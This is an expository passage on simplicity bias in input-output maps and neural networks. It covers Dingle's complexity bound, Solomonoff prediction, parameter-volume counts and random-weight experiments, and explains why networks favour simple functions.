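Dingle and colleagues list five conditions for the bound to be useful:

1. The map must be simple compared with a typical output. Otherwise the description of *x* could be long even if its position on the list were short.
2. There must be many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can have far more inputs than others.
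3. There must be many outputs.
4. The map must be nonlinear, because a linear map cannot favour any of its outputs.
5. Few of the outputs should only look complex. The digits of π have a short program, for example, but a compressor finds no pattern in them.

A map can meet the second condition and still spread its inputs evenly. If a map copies the first half of its input and ignores the rest, every output has the same share. This map doesn't break the bound, which limits the shares of complex outputs but doesn't require simple outputs to have larger ones. (It is linear, so it fails the fourth condition.)

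To test the bound, Dingle and colleagues used systems from several sciences and turned each output into a string of bits that they could compress.

| System | Input | Output | Share of outputs that receive half of the inputs | Slope *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding of RNA, a molecule related to DNA | Sequence of 55 chemical letters | Which letters bond with each other | Under 0.1% | 0.32 |
| Equations for a daily biological rhythm | Values of 15 parameters | Whether a concentration rises or falls at each of 50 times | 2% | 0.31 |
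| Financial trading model | Random shocks | Whether a value is above or below its equilibrium at each of 40 times | 0.6% | 0.60 |
| Model of plant growth | Set of growth rules | Shape of the branches | 3% | 0.13 |

In all four systems, the largest volume at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. The researchers did not fit the slopes to this pattern. They calculated each one from the number of possible outputs and the highest complexity among them:

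a ≈ log₂(number of outputs) / (highest value of K̃)

With this slope and *b* = 0, the limit for the most complex output equals the average volume. The slope is the more impressive success, because the constant *b*, which sets the height of the line, came from the data. The slopes are all less than 1, so one extra bit of estimated complexity lowers the limit by less than half. For RNA, ten extra bits divide it by about nine. But we can't compare these slopes directly with the halving per bit in the count of programs, because the compressor's bits are not true Kolmogorov bits.

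The same paper includes a system that breaks the first condition. It turns one list of 32 bits into another using a 32-by-32 grid of numbers, each chosen at random to be 1 or −1. For each row of the grid, the map multiplies the numbers by the input bits, adds up the results and outputs 0 if the total is negative and 1 otherwise. Describing the grid takes 1,024 bits, but writing out any output in full takes only 32. The map was strongly biased, since over half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but the outputs produced by the most inputs were no simpler than the rest. When each row of the grid was instead a copy of the row above shifted by one step, simplicity bias appeared only if the first row was simple.

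So premise 2 requires the bias to come from a map too simple to have particular complex outputs built into it, and a large imbalance in volume is not enough. Later work has reported simplicity bias in protein structures, dynamical systems, deep neural networks and other systems, according to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*. But there is still no full account of which systems will show it, as *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) notes.

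### Simple outputs with little volume

The bound has no counterpart to the left-hand side of the coding theorem. On a universal machine, every simple string has a short program, which is one of the possible inputs, so the string must have a high probability. A weaker map may have no such input. Alaskandarani and Dingle explain that a simple map that gave high probability to a complex output would in effect be creating information, which is impossible, but that giving low probability to a simple output doesn't create any. Many maps have simple outputs that no input produces.

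*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) gives several examples of simple outputs with low probability. One of its maps is a finite-state transducer, a very basic computer that reads one bit at a time, writes one bit for each bit it reads, and stores only which of five states it is in. The string of 15 zeros followed by 15 ones is simple, but to produce it the machine has to switch from zeros to ones after exactly 15 steps, and it has too little memory to count that far. It therefore needs an input that marks the right step, and few inputs do that.

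They also ran all of the roughly one billion RNA sequences of 15 letters through a standard folding program and obtained 346 structures. Two of these were symmetrical and had the same estimated complexity, but one was about 560 times as common as the other. The other was rarer because it contained several isolated bonds, which are difficult to form for physical reasons unrelated to the complexity of the structure's description.

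Alaskandarani and Dingle tried to predict which of two outputs was more probable by choosing the one with the lower estimated complexity, guessing when there was a tie. They did this for the finite-state transducer, RNA, random polynomial curves, and economic time series from the World Bank. For the time series, a pattern's probability was how often it occurred in the data. They picked the pairs either by selecting outputs in proportion to their probability or by giving every output they had found an equal chance.

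| System | Correct when probable outputs were picked more often | Correct when all outputs were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state transducer | 79% | 63% |
| Economic time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA structures | 78% | 71% |
| Polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so complexity is a useful guide in all four systems. But when each of the transducer's outputs was equally likely to be picked, more than a third of the predictions were wrong, including some that were only guesses between outputs of equal complexity. The transducer's figure is the most reliable in the last column, because it was the only system the researchers sampled thoroughly. They probably missed many rare outputs in the other systems, so the true success rates there are likely to be lower.

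Simple outputs with low probability may be numerous, but together they can't take up much of the total volume. Dingle and colleagues showed that outputs at least *Δ* bits below the upper limit, meaning that their volume is smaller than the limit by a factor of 2^*Δ* or more, have a combined volume of at most

2^(−Δ + 1 + c)

where *c* is again an unknown constant. If we ignore the constant, outputs that are 10 or more bits below the limit receive at most about one input in 500. The reason is that the upper limits themselves, added up over all outputs, come to no more than a constant. If every output in a group falls below its limit by a factor of a thousand, the group's total volume must be about a thousandth of that constant or less.

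A random input is therefore likely to give an output whose volume is close to the limit for its complexity. This supports the volume argument as a claim about what to expect from a random setting. It gives much weaker support to a claim about a particular function we want a network to learn, because that function could be simple and still have almost no volume.

Training data can make this worse. The one-in-500 figure applies to an input chosen before anyone has seen any data. If the data rule out nearly all the functions with large volumes, most of the remaining functions may have volumes far below their limits, and we could infer little about their relative volumes from their complexity.

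Alaskandarani and Dingle draw a similar lesson for neural networks. If networks and nature both behaved like universal machines, simple functions would have a high probability in both. But neither need behave like one, so the simple functions that networks favour could differ from those common in nature. Premise 4 requires the functions worth learning to be simple "in the same sense" as the functions with large volumes, and the theory of limited maps does not guarantee this.

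### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff used algorithmic probability to predict the next item in a sequence. Suppose we have seen a string of bits *x* and want the probability that the next bit is 1. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that a program made of random coin flips produces output beginning with *x*, whatever comes afterwards. Solomonoff's prediction is

probability that 1 comes next = M(x followed by 1) / M(x)

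This is an example of Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis (here, each program) and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the data. In the simplest case, each new observation eliminates every program that predicted something else, and the remaining programs keep their relative probabilities. If a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program both fit all the data so far, the 10-bit program is still 1,024 times as probable as the 20-bit one.

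If a program of *k* bits generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most *k* mistakes, where a mistake means giving the bit that actually comes next a probability of one half or less. The correct program starts with a share of 2^(−*k*) and never loses it, because it is never wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the programs' remaining total share, so after *m* mistakes at most 2^(−*m*) of the original total is left. That remainder must include the correct program's 2^(−*k*), so *m* cannot be greater than *k*. If the sequence follows a 20-bit rule, the predictor makes at most 20 mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

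The general version measures error by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. A prediction of one half has a loss of one bit, and confident wrong predictions have larger losses. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that a Bayesian mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most −log₂ *w* bits, where *w* is that predictor's starting weight. With a starting weight of 2^(−*k*), the extra loss is at most *k* bits. The proof doesn't require simpler predictors to have more weight, but the limit is lower for predictors that start with more weight.

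No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, as we can show with an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used against Carnap. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. The predictor never favours the correct bit of this sequence. Solomonoff's predictor eventually succeeds on every sequence that a computer can generate, so it can't be one of these predictors.

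In 2025 Lucius Bushnaq restated Solomonoff's method for a learner that predicts labels for inputs, as a neural network does. His version, published in *From SLT to AIT* by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, gives every program of a fixed length *L* the same probability. If a function's shortest program is much shorter than *L*, a great many programs of length *L* compute it, because any "garbage bits" can fill the remaining space. Giving programs equal probability therefore makes simple functions exponentially more probable than complex ones.

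This gives the principle of indifference a much better result than equal weight on functions did, but the preference for simple functions still depends on the choice of machine. A machine that reads its program as a plain list of outputs would give every function the same weight again, and a machine with a particular function built in would give that function half of all the programs. Goodfire's post argues that switching between the machines people would normally consider usually makes programs only slightly longer. This is reasonable in practice, but it assumes people have already ruled out the odd machines.

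The restated method has a similar limit on error. Its total expected log loss is at most the complexity of the process that generates the labels, plus any unavoidable loss from randomness in the labels. Unlike the guarantees of standard learning theory, this limit doesn't require training cases and new cases to come from the same distribution. Suppose a learner sees only outdoor photographs of animals and then has to label indoor ones. It may make mistakes at first if several programs give the same labels to the outdoor photographs but different labels to the indoor ones. But these mistakes count towards the same limit, and each one shifts weight away from the programs that caused it. The limit applies to a learner that keeps learning from the correct answers, so it doesn't guarantee that the first indoor prediction will be right.

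The post also considers a version that a computer could run, which includes only programs that stay within fixed limits on time and memory. Its total error is at most that of any program within those limits, plus the length of that program's shortest version. This bound is useful only if some short and fast program predicts the data well. Bushnaq says that such programs seem to exist for many real problems and that he doesn't know why.

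He derives a similar limit for neural networks, using volumes of parameter settings instead of shares of programs. But weights are harder to ignore than surplus bits, because a computer never reads past the end of its program, while a network normally uses all of its weights in every calculation. According to Goodfire's post, Bushnaq was trying to prove that some networks have the same bias as a universal machine, and found it hard to design a network whose unused weights could take any values without affecting the result.

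## How a network's spare weights give some functions more settings

A network normally uses all of its weights, but some can still be spare, and this gives some functions more settings than others. We can see part of how this happens in a network so small that we can list everything it does.

### The smallest network

The network takes two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. It has no bias term. The two weights come independently from one distribution that is symmetric around zero, such as a bell curve.

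For the input 00, the sum is zero whatever the weights are, so the output is always 0. The other three outputs depend only on whether *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₁ + *w*₂ are positive.

| Weights | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Always 0 | 1/4 |
| Both positive | 0, 1, 1, 1 | OR (1 unless both inputs are 0) | 1/4 |
| *w*₁ positive, *w*₂ negative, *w*₁ larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 1 | Copy *x*₁ | 1/8 |
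| *w*₁ positive, *w*₂ negative, *w*₂ larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 0 | *x*₁ and not *x*₂ | 1/8 |
| *w*₂ positive, *w*₁ negative, *w*₂ larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Copy *x*₂ | 1/8 |
| *w*₂ positive, *w*₁ negative, *w*₁ larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 0 | *x*₂ and not *x*₁ | 1/8 |

"Always 0" has twice the volume of "copy *x*₁" because it puts fewer conditions on the weights. It only requires both weights to be negative, while "copy *x*₁" requires particular signs and a *w*₁ that is larger in magnitude than the other weight. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) found in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* that complex functions also typically put more conditions on the weights than simple ones do in larger networks of this type.

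Two binary inputs allow sixteen functions, so ten have no volume. Eight of these output 1 for the input 00, which this network cannot do. The other two are XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and AND, which outputs 1 only when both are. XOR would need two positive weights whose sum is not positive, and AND would need two non-positive weights whose sum is positive. No setting computes AND, even though hardly anyone would call it complex.

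A bias term makes AND possible. If it is drawn from the same bell curve as the weights, AND has a volume of about 1.5 per cent, and OR's volume drops from 25 per cent to about 4.2 per cent. AND and OR are equally short as formulas, but OR has nearly three times the volume. XOR remains impossible, because no single weighted sum can produce it.

### Counting the inputs that give 1

In the table, the network outputs 1 for none of the four inputs with probability 1/4. It also has a probability of 1/4 of doing so for exactly one input, for exactly two, and for exactly three. Mingard and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of inputs. If a network of this type has *n* binary inputs, and *T* is the number of input combinations for which it outputs 1, then

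P(T = t) = 2^(−n) for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1

For the proof, suppose we draw the sizes of the weights first and then their signs. Let *A* be the total size of the positive weights. For each input combination, let *s* be the total size of the positive weights whose input is 0 plus that of the negative weights whose input is 1. The network's sum is then *A* − *s*, so it outputs 1 exactly when *s* is less than *A*. For each input combination, *s* is the total of a different subset of the sizes, and together the combinations cover every subset.

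Suppose three weights have sizes 4, 2 and 1, so the subset totals are the whole numbers from 0 to 7. If the 4 and the 1 are positive and the 2 is negative, *A* is 5, and the network outputs 1 for the five combinations where *s* is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each of the eight patterns of signs gives a different *A*, and so a different number of 1s from 0 to 7. The patterns are equally likely, so each number of 1s is equally likely too. Other sizes work the same way as long as no two subsets have the same total, and with continuous weights a tie has probability zero.

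A random network with seven inputs has 128 possible input combinations, and a quarter of the time it outputs 1 for fewer than 32 of them. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, that would happen less than once in a hundred million draws. This distribution of outputs is close to the method of counting coin tosses that gave equal weight to each number of heads, which allowed learning from experience.

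The theorem gives the most volume per function to the most lopsided functions, because there are so few of them. With seven inputs, "always 0" has a volume of 1/128. The network can compute only seven functions that output 1 for a single combination of inputs, and together they also have a volume of 1/128, so their average is 1/896. For each number of 1s near sixty-four, far more functions share 1/128, so their average volume is much smaller.

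A lopsided function is simple in one respect, since we can describe it by listing its few exceptions. Mingard and colleagues showed that a function with *t* 1s has a formula with at most *nt* − 1 ANDs and ORs. But some simple functions aren't lopsided, such as "copy the last input", which outputs 1 for half of all combinations. With five inputs and weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, its volume is 1/3,840, compared with 1/32 for "always 0". That is still about three times the average for functions with the same number of 1s, and with bell-curve weights, it is about ten times the average. So some simple functions also have larger volumes than other functions with equally many 1s. Unlike the theorem's result, the size of this difference depends on the distribution of the weights.

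The volumes also depend on how we write the inputs. If we write −1 in place of 0, the two-input network can compute only four functions, which copy or reverse either input, and each has a volume of 1/4. It can't compute "always 0" because opposite inputs always give opposite outputs. Mingard and colleagues regard this as an exception caused by an unusual symmetry, and found that the preference for lopsided functions returned when they added layers.

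### Relabelling and silencing hidden units

Larger networks have hidden units, which compute the sums in the middle layers. Each unit has incoming weights, which it applies to the previous layer's results, and outgoing weights, which the next layer applies to the unit's result.

If we swap two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, the network computes the same function. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. Some networks pass each sum through tanh, an S-shaped curve that is symmetric around zero. In these networks, we can also reverse the signs of a unit's bias and all its weights without changing the function. For ten units, this gives 1,024 variations of each order, or about 3.7 billion settings for one function.

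These settings easily satisfy premise 1 of the volume argument, that many settings compute the same function. They give little support to premise 2, that simpler functions have more settings, because nearly every function has the same number, 3.7 billion. Sussmann proved in 1992 that for almost every setting of a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, swaps and sign reversals are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) describes this theorem.

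The exceptions are settings that compute something a network with fewer units could also compute. Farrugia-Roberts lists the ways a unit can be redundant. If its outgoing weight is zero, it has no effect, so its incoming weight and bias term can take any values. If its incoming weight is zero, it adds the same amount for every input, so the output's bias term could replace it. If two units have the same incoming weight and bias term, or exactly opposite ones, a single unit could replace both, and only the combined effect of their outgoing weights matters.

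A network can have something like the surplus bits of a computer program, but a unit has no effect only if some weight has exactly the right value. When weights can be any real number, the probability of an exact zero is zero, so we have to measure the volume of settings that come close. If each weight can take only a few values, we can count the settings.

### A complete count

One example is a network with a single input *x*, which can be any number, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies *x* by its incoming weight, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by its outgoing weight. The output is the sum of the two units' results. Each of the four weights can be −1, 0 or 1, so there are 81 settings.

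A single unit has nine settings. In five of them, at least one weight is zero, so the unit always outputs 0. The other four give the positive part of *x* (*x* when it is positive and otherwise 0) and its three mirror images.

| Function | Units needed | Number of such functions | Settings for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 | 29 |
| Positive part of *x*, or a mirror image of it | 1 | 4 | 10 |
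| *x*, −*x*, the absolute value of *x*, or minus the absolute value | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Twice the positive part of *x*, or a mirror image of it | 2 | 4 | 1 |

One unit can compute the positive part of *x* alone if the other always outputs 0, which it does in five of its nine settings. Either unit can be the one that computes it, so the function has ten settings. "Always 0" has 29 settings, 25 in which both units always output 0 and four in which their outputs cancel out. The functions that need both units have no spare weights. Some of them have two settings instead of one, but only because we can swap the units.

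The function that returns *x* unchanged has two settings, while the positive part of *x* has ten. Its formula is about as simple as a formula can be, but this network has to build the function from two halves. The number of settings depends on how many units a function needs, not necessarily on how long its formula is.

### A guaranteed share in larger networks

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, generalised this kind of count. Suppose a network has *d* inputs, one hidden layer of *h* units, a single yes-or-no output and no bias terms. Each weight has *Q* possible values, including zero, all equally likely. Suppose also that a smaller network with *k* hidden units, which they call the teacher, computes some function *f*.

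The larger network, or student, computes *f* too if *k* of its units have the same weights as the teacher's and the outgoing weights of all its other units are zero. Matching the teacher fixes *k*(*d* + 1) weights, and silencing the others fixes *h* − *k* more. That makes *kd* + *h* weights in total. The incoming weights of the silent units can be anything, so

V(f) ≥ Q^(−(kd + h))

For the positive part of *x* in the 81-setting network, this guarantees three settings, and the true number is ten.

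Suppose the student has 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and four possible values for each of its 1,100 weights. For a function that needs two units, 22 weights have to match the teacher's and 98 have to be zero to silence the other units, which leaves 980 free. The guaranteed share is 4^(−120). A function that needs five units fixes 150 weights, so its guaranteed share is 4^(−150). Most of the fixed weights are the zeros that silence unused units, but their number is nearly the same for both functions (98 and 95). Each further unit that a function needs fixes ten more weights, which divides its guaranteed share by about a million.

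Swapping units reduces this difference a little. There are 9,900 ordered ways to choose two of the student's hundred units to match a two-unit teacher, and about nine billion ways to choose five to match a five-unit teacher. Even with these choices included, the guarantee for the two-unit function is more than a trillion times the guarantee for the five-unit function.

These are minimum shares, so comparing them doesn't strictly prove that the two-unit function has more volume. The five-unit function could have many settings that the count missed, and the general upper limit on volume excludes this only for functions that are complex enough. Simple maps can give a simple output almost no volume, but the guarantee rules this out for a network when a much smaller network of the same kind computes the function.

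Adding spare units gives the two-unit function far more settings but lowers its guaranteed share. If the student has 1,000 hidden units instead of 100, that share falls to 4^(−1,020), because there are 900 more units to silence. The five-unit function's guaranteed share falls by the same factor, so the ratio between the two guarantees stays the same.

### How many examples guess and check needs

Buzaglo and colleagues used the guarantee to calculate how much data a learner would need if it relied on volume alone. Their learner uses guess and check, drawing random settings until one fits all the training data, without gradient descent. With shares as small as 4^(−120), this would take too long to run in practice, but its results would depend only on the volumes of the functions that fit.

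If the teacher's function has volume *V*, it turns up after about 1/*V* guesses on average. The learner has stopped by then, since this function fits any data the teacher labels. In effect it chooses from a list of about 1/*V* functions that the data had no part in selecting. A function that is wrong for more than a share *ε* of cases has a probability of less than e^(−*εN*) of getting *N* independent examples right. The probability that any such function on the list passes the test is therefore at most about e^(−*εN*)/*V*, which becomes small once *N* is large enough. In the exact version, the error is at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ* if

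N > (ln(1/V) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes this as learning from a finite list whose length depends on the function's volume, not on the number of parameters.

When a student network with 1,100 weights learns the two-unit function, about 3,550 examples are enough for a 95 per cent chance that its error is at most 5 per cent. The standard calculation, which treats every setting of all 1,100 weights as a separate candidate, gives a figure of about 30,600 examples.

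Silencing a surplus unit takes more zero weights in networks with several hidden layers, because one weight must be zero for every teacher unit in the next layer. In some common designs, each hidden unit also has an adjustable number that multiplies its whole weighted sum. Fewer parameters then have to be zero, since setting that multiplier and the unit's bias to zero silences the unit completely. The following figures are for a student with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and a teacher with two hidden layers of 50 units each. Each weight has four possible values, and the error and probability are the same as before.

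| Method of counting | Weights counted | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the student's weights | 1,103,001 | 31 million |
| Weights that have to be right in a plain student | 56,101 | 1.6 million |
| Weights that have to be right in a student with multipliers | 11,552 | 320,000 |
| All of the teacher's weights | 7,651 | 210,000 |

Although the student has more than a hundred times as many weights as the teacher, with multipliers it needs only about one and a half times as many examples as the teacher's size would require.

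Buzaglo and colleagues also showed that, with enough training examples, settings with an error above *ε* very probably make up only a small share of all the settings that fit the data. The upper bound on this share shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. For cases where a narrow teacher exists, this result proves the volume hypothesis, which is the claim that low-error settings make up most of those that fit the data.

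It is less clear whether this holds for networks in general. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which a network multiplies several grids of weights together. They proved that guess and check generalises better as the number of layers increases, but found a "stark contrast" between deep networks and wide ones. For networks whose layers only multiply and add, *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives the same limit of 22 examples for three students that learn from one teacher with five hidden units.

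### Narrow networks as a measure of simplicity

The guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues requires each weight to have a finite number of equally likely values, including zero, whereas engineers usually draw starting weights from a bell curve. Ordinary 32-bit weights require sixteen times as many examples as 2-bit weights. The guarantee also requires that a hidden unit whose sum is zero output zero, and that the teacher have as many layers as the student and label every example correctly. A version for imperfect teachers exists, but the number of examples it needs grows with 1/*ε*² instead of 1/*ε*.

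"Simple" here means that a narrow network of the same kind, the teacher, can compute the function. Such a function has a fairly short description, consisting of the teacher's design and its few weights. But some functions with short descriptions are not simple in this sense. A short program can test whether a binary number is prime by trying possible divisors, but a network with one hidden layer of two units has only two weighted sums of the digits to work with, which is far too little for that task. In general, if the teacher's first layer has fewer units than there are inputs, its output cannot change when the inputs change in certain combined ways. Buzaglo and colleagues reply that many real datasets vary in relatively few directions, and that this restriction matters less for image networks, which start from only three colour channels.

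A different way of building functions gives a different measure of simplicity. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, considered large random formulas made of ANDs, ORs, inputs and negated inputs. A function of *n* inputs whose shortest formula has *L* ANDs and ORs has a probability of at least

(1/4) × (1/(8n))^L

For AND with two inputs, this is at least 1/64, although AND had no volume at all in the two-weight network. For XOR, which needs three ANDs and ORs, it is at least about 1 in 16,000. Berchenko stresses the difference between choosing a function at random, which prevents learning, and constructing one at random. Someone who constructs random formulas until one fits the data will do better than chance on new cases once there are enough examples relative to *L* × log *n*.

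We don't know whether the functions behind real tasks are simple in the sense the guarantee for networks requires. Buzaglo and colleagues made a rough calculation for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ResNet18, a standard image network that gets about 30 per cent of test pictures wrong. Their formula predicts that error rate only if there is a teacher an eighth as wide as ResNet18, with about 241,000 parameters. They could not check whether such a teacher exists, because training a network that narrow might fail to find the right weights even if they exist.

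## Which functions networks with random weights compute

The guarantee for narrow networks gives minimum volumes, and only under conditions that ordinary networks may not meet. We can test premise 2, that simpler functions have more parameter settings, more directly by drawing random weights many times and seeing which functions the network computes.

### Ten billion random settings

Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with a network small enough to check on every possible input. It takes seven binary digits, passes them through two hidden layers of 40 units each, and outputs 0 or 1. The hidden units are ReLUs, which replace negative sums with zero. There are 128 possible inputs, so we can write each function as a string of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions. The researchers checked that the network can compute almost all of them.

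They drew ten million settings from each of several distributions, and ten billion from one, and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions had the same volume, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice. Instead, some functions appeared again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least common, the volume of the function in place *r* was close to

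P(r) = 1 / (r × ln(2^128)) ≈ 1 / (89r)

The most common function therefore takes up about 1 per cent of the settings, and the thousandth most common takes up about one in 89,000. This pattern, known as Zipf's law, also roughly describes how often different words occur in a long text.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the volumes span 39 orders of magnitude by extending the law to all 2^128 functions. Ten billion draws can't measure volumes much below one in ten billion, so they cover about eight orders of magnitude and roughly the first hundred million places in the ranking. The case for extending the law is that its formula has no adjustable constants. Its height is set by requiring the volumes of all 2^128 functions to add up to 1, and the observed functions match that height. The unobserved functions must therefore have about as much total volume as the law gives them, nearly four-fifths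 of the whole, though the draws can't show how that volume is divided among them.

### Volume and complexity

The researchers measured complexity using the Lempel–Ziv count of distinct patterns in the string of 128 outputs. They averaged the counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiplied the average by seven, the number of bits needed to specify a position in the string.

In a sample of a hundred million parameter settings, every function with a large volume had low complexity. The largest volume at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, as the general upper limit for simple maps predicts. The researchers left out functions that appeared only once, because one appearance is too few to estimate how rare a function is.

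The choice of distribution for the weights made very little difference to the ranking curve. For a ReLU network without bias terms, part of the reason is that doubling all the weights multiplies every output before the final yes-or-no step by the same positive factor, so no answer changes. The width of the distribution therefore has no effect on the volumes for such a network.

The number of layers mattered more. Going from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common, probably because the network could compute more functions. Going from two hidden layers to eight made simple functions more common again.

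For larger networks, functions repeat too rarely for anyone to estimate their probabilities by counting. Valle Pérez and colleagues used 250 random settings of a convolutional network, which applies the same small grids of weights all over a picture, to sort 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 into two classes. There are 2^1,000 ways to do that, so no sorting was likely to occur twice. The researchers instead calculated the probabilities, using the fact that the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights follow a many-dimensional bell curve. They had checked this method on ten pictures of handwritten digits, where the calculated probabilities closely matched those they got by counting repeats in ten million draws.

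The critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different output, served as a proxy for complexity. Sortings with a lower ratio were more probable.

They also calculated how likely a random network is to give 10,000 training pictures their correct labels, for three collections of pictures, each sorted into two broad classes. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the labels with random ones, so the true labels have far more volume than random labels for the same pictures. This gives some support to premise 4, that the functions worth learning are simple in the relevant sense, at least for these three collections.

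### Ordered and chaotic networks

These results show that networks favour simple functions and that they generalise, but not that one causes the other. A ReLU network's bias towards simple functions barely changes with the width of its weight distribution, so researchers could not easily weaken the bias to see whether generalisation would suffer. In 2025, Mingard, Rees and colleagues managed to weaken it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by replacing the ReLUs with tanh units, whose S-shaped curve is nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends.

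The size of the starting weights in a tanh network strongly affects how the network changes small differences between inputs. Let *σ*_w be the width of the bell curve from which the weights are drawn, adjusted for the number of units in each layer. If two inputs differ slightly, each layer multiplies the difference by roughly *σ*_w, as long as the units' weighted sums are small enough to stay on the straight part of the tanh curve.

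Without bias terms, if *σ*_w is below 1, the difference between two inputs shrinks from layer to layer, and a deep network gives almost the same output for all inputs. Physicists call this the ordered regime. If *σ*_w is above 1, the difference grows until the flat ends of the activation curve stop it, and two similar inputs can end up with unrelated outputs. This is the chaotic regime.

In a supplement to the paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues work out what happens at the chaotic extreme, where the layers are infinitely wide, there are infinitely many of them, and *σ*_w is unlimited. The outputs for different inputs become independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With *m* inputs, every function therefore has the same volume:

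P(f) = 2^(−m)

This gives every function equal weight, which makes learning impossible. Premise 2 is therefore false for some networks, even though they have enormous numbers of spare parameters.

The experiments did not come close to that extreme. Mingard and colleagues used networks with seven binary inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units, and drew a hundred million parameter settings for values of *σ*_w from 1 to 8. At *σ*_w = 1 the volumes were much like those of a ReLU network, and the bias towards simple functions weakened as *σ*_w rose.

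The researchers then chose target functions to supply the correct outputs. For each target, they trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64. When the target was simple, networks that started with *σ*_w = 1 made far fewer mistakes than those that started with *σ*_w = 8. The advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and for very complex targets both did badly. A learner that chose with equal probability among all functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing, whatever the target.

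The networks also made different mistakes. With *σ*_w = 1, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target, whereas with *σ*_w = 8 the learned functions were usually more complex. In one test with 100 training inputs, an estimated complexity of about 70 completely separated the functions learned by networks that started at 1 from the more complex ones learned by networks that started at 8.

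Larger networks showed the same pattern on images. These were tanh networks with layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They generalised worse with larger *σ*_w and with more layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. So extra layers can strengthen the bias towards simple functions in a ReLU network and weaken it in a tanh network with large weights.

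This is better evidence than a correlation, since the researchers changed the bias and generalisation changed with it. But larger starting weights also change where gradient descent begins and how it moves, so the volumes may not explain the whole difference. To separate these effects, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results from volumes alone, without gradient descent. Their predictions followed the main trends in the trained networks.

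Engineers don't normally use weights as large as *σ*_w = 8, so the failure of premise 2 in the chaotic regime matters little in practice. But it shows that having many parameters is not enough to produce the bias. The type of unit, the number of layers and the size of the weights all affect it.

There is less evidence for other network designs. Mingard and colleagues cite work by Bhattamishra and others on transformers, the networks behind current chatbots. Bhattamishra's group measured sensitivity, which is how often changing one input digit changes the output. Their results resembled those for ordinary networks, where random weights give functions that are much less sensitive than functions chosen at random.

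### The total volume at each level of complexity

Even the network with *σ*_w = 8 is much more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions have about 10^25 times the average volume. But the average is only about 3 × 10^(−39), so each of these functions should turn up about once in 30 trillion draws. Nearly every draw gives a complex function because there are so many more of them.

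There are roughly 2^*K* functions of complexity *K*, so the total volume at each level is

total volume at level K ≈ 2^K × (typical volume of one function at level K)

Suppose the typical volume is proportional to 2^(−*αK*), where *α* sets how steeply it falls. The total is then proportional to 2^((1 − *α*)*K*). The table compares two values of *α*, with totals given relative to the volume of a single function of complexity zero.

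| Complexity | Number of functions | Total volume if *α* = 1 | Total volume if *α* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1,000 | 1 | 32 |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 1 | about 1,000 |
| 40 bits | about 1 trillion | 1 | about 1 million |

A 10-bit function has about 1,000 times as much volume as a 20-bit function if *α* = 1, and 32 times as much if *α* = 1/2. But if *α* = 1/2, a random parameter setting is far more likely to give one of the 40-bit functions than one of the 10-bit functions. If *α* = 1, every level of complexity is equally likely. A random network would usually be simple only if *α* were greater than 1.

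Even if each simple function has more volume than each complex one, it doesn't follow that a network with random weights probably computes a simple function, though people often infer this. Complex functions can have more volume in total because there are more of them. Similarly, a country's largest city has more residents than any other city, but a person picked at random from the country probably doesn't live there.

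Zipf's law gives a similar result without any measure of complexity. The volumes from place 2^*k* to place 2^(*k* + 1) add up to about 1/128, whatever *k* is. Half of all draws should therefore land beyond place 2^64, on functions so rare that nobody would ever see one twice.

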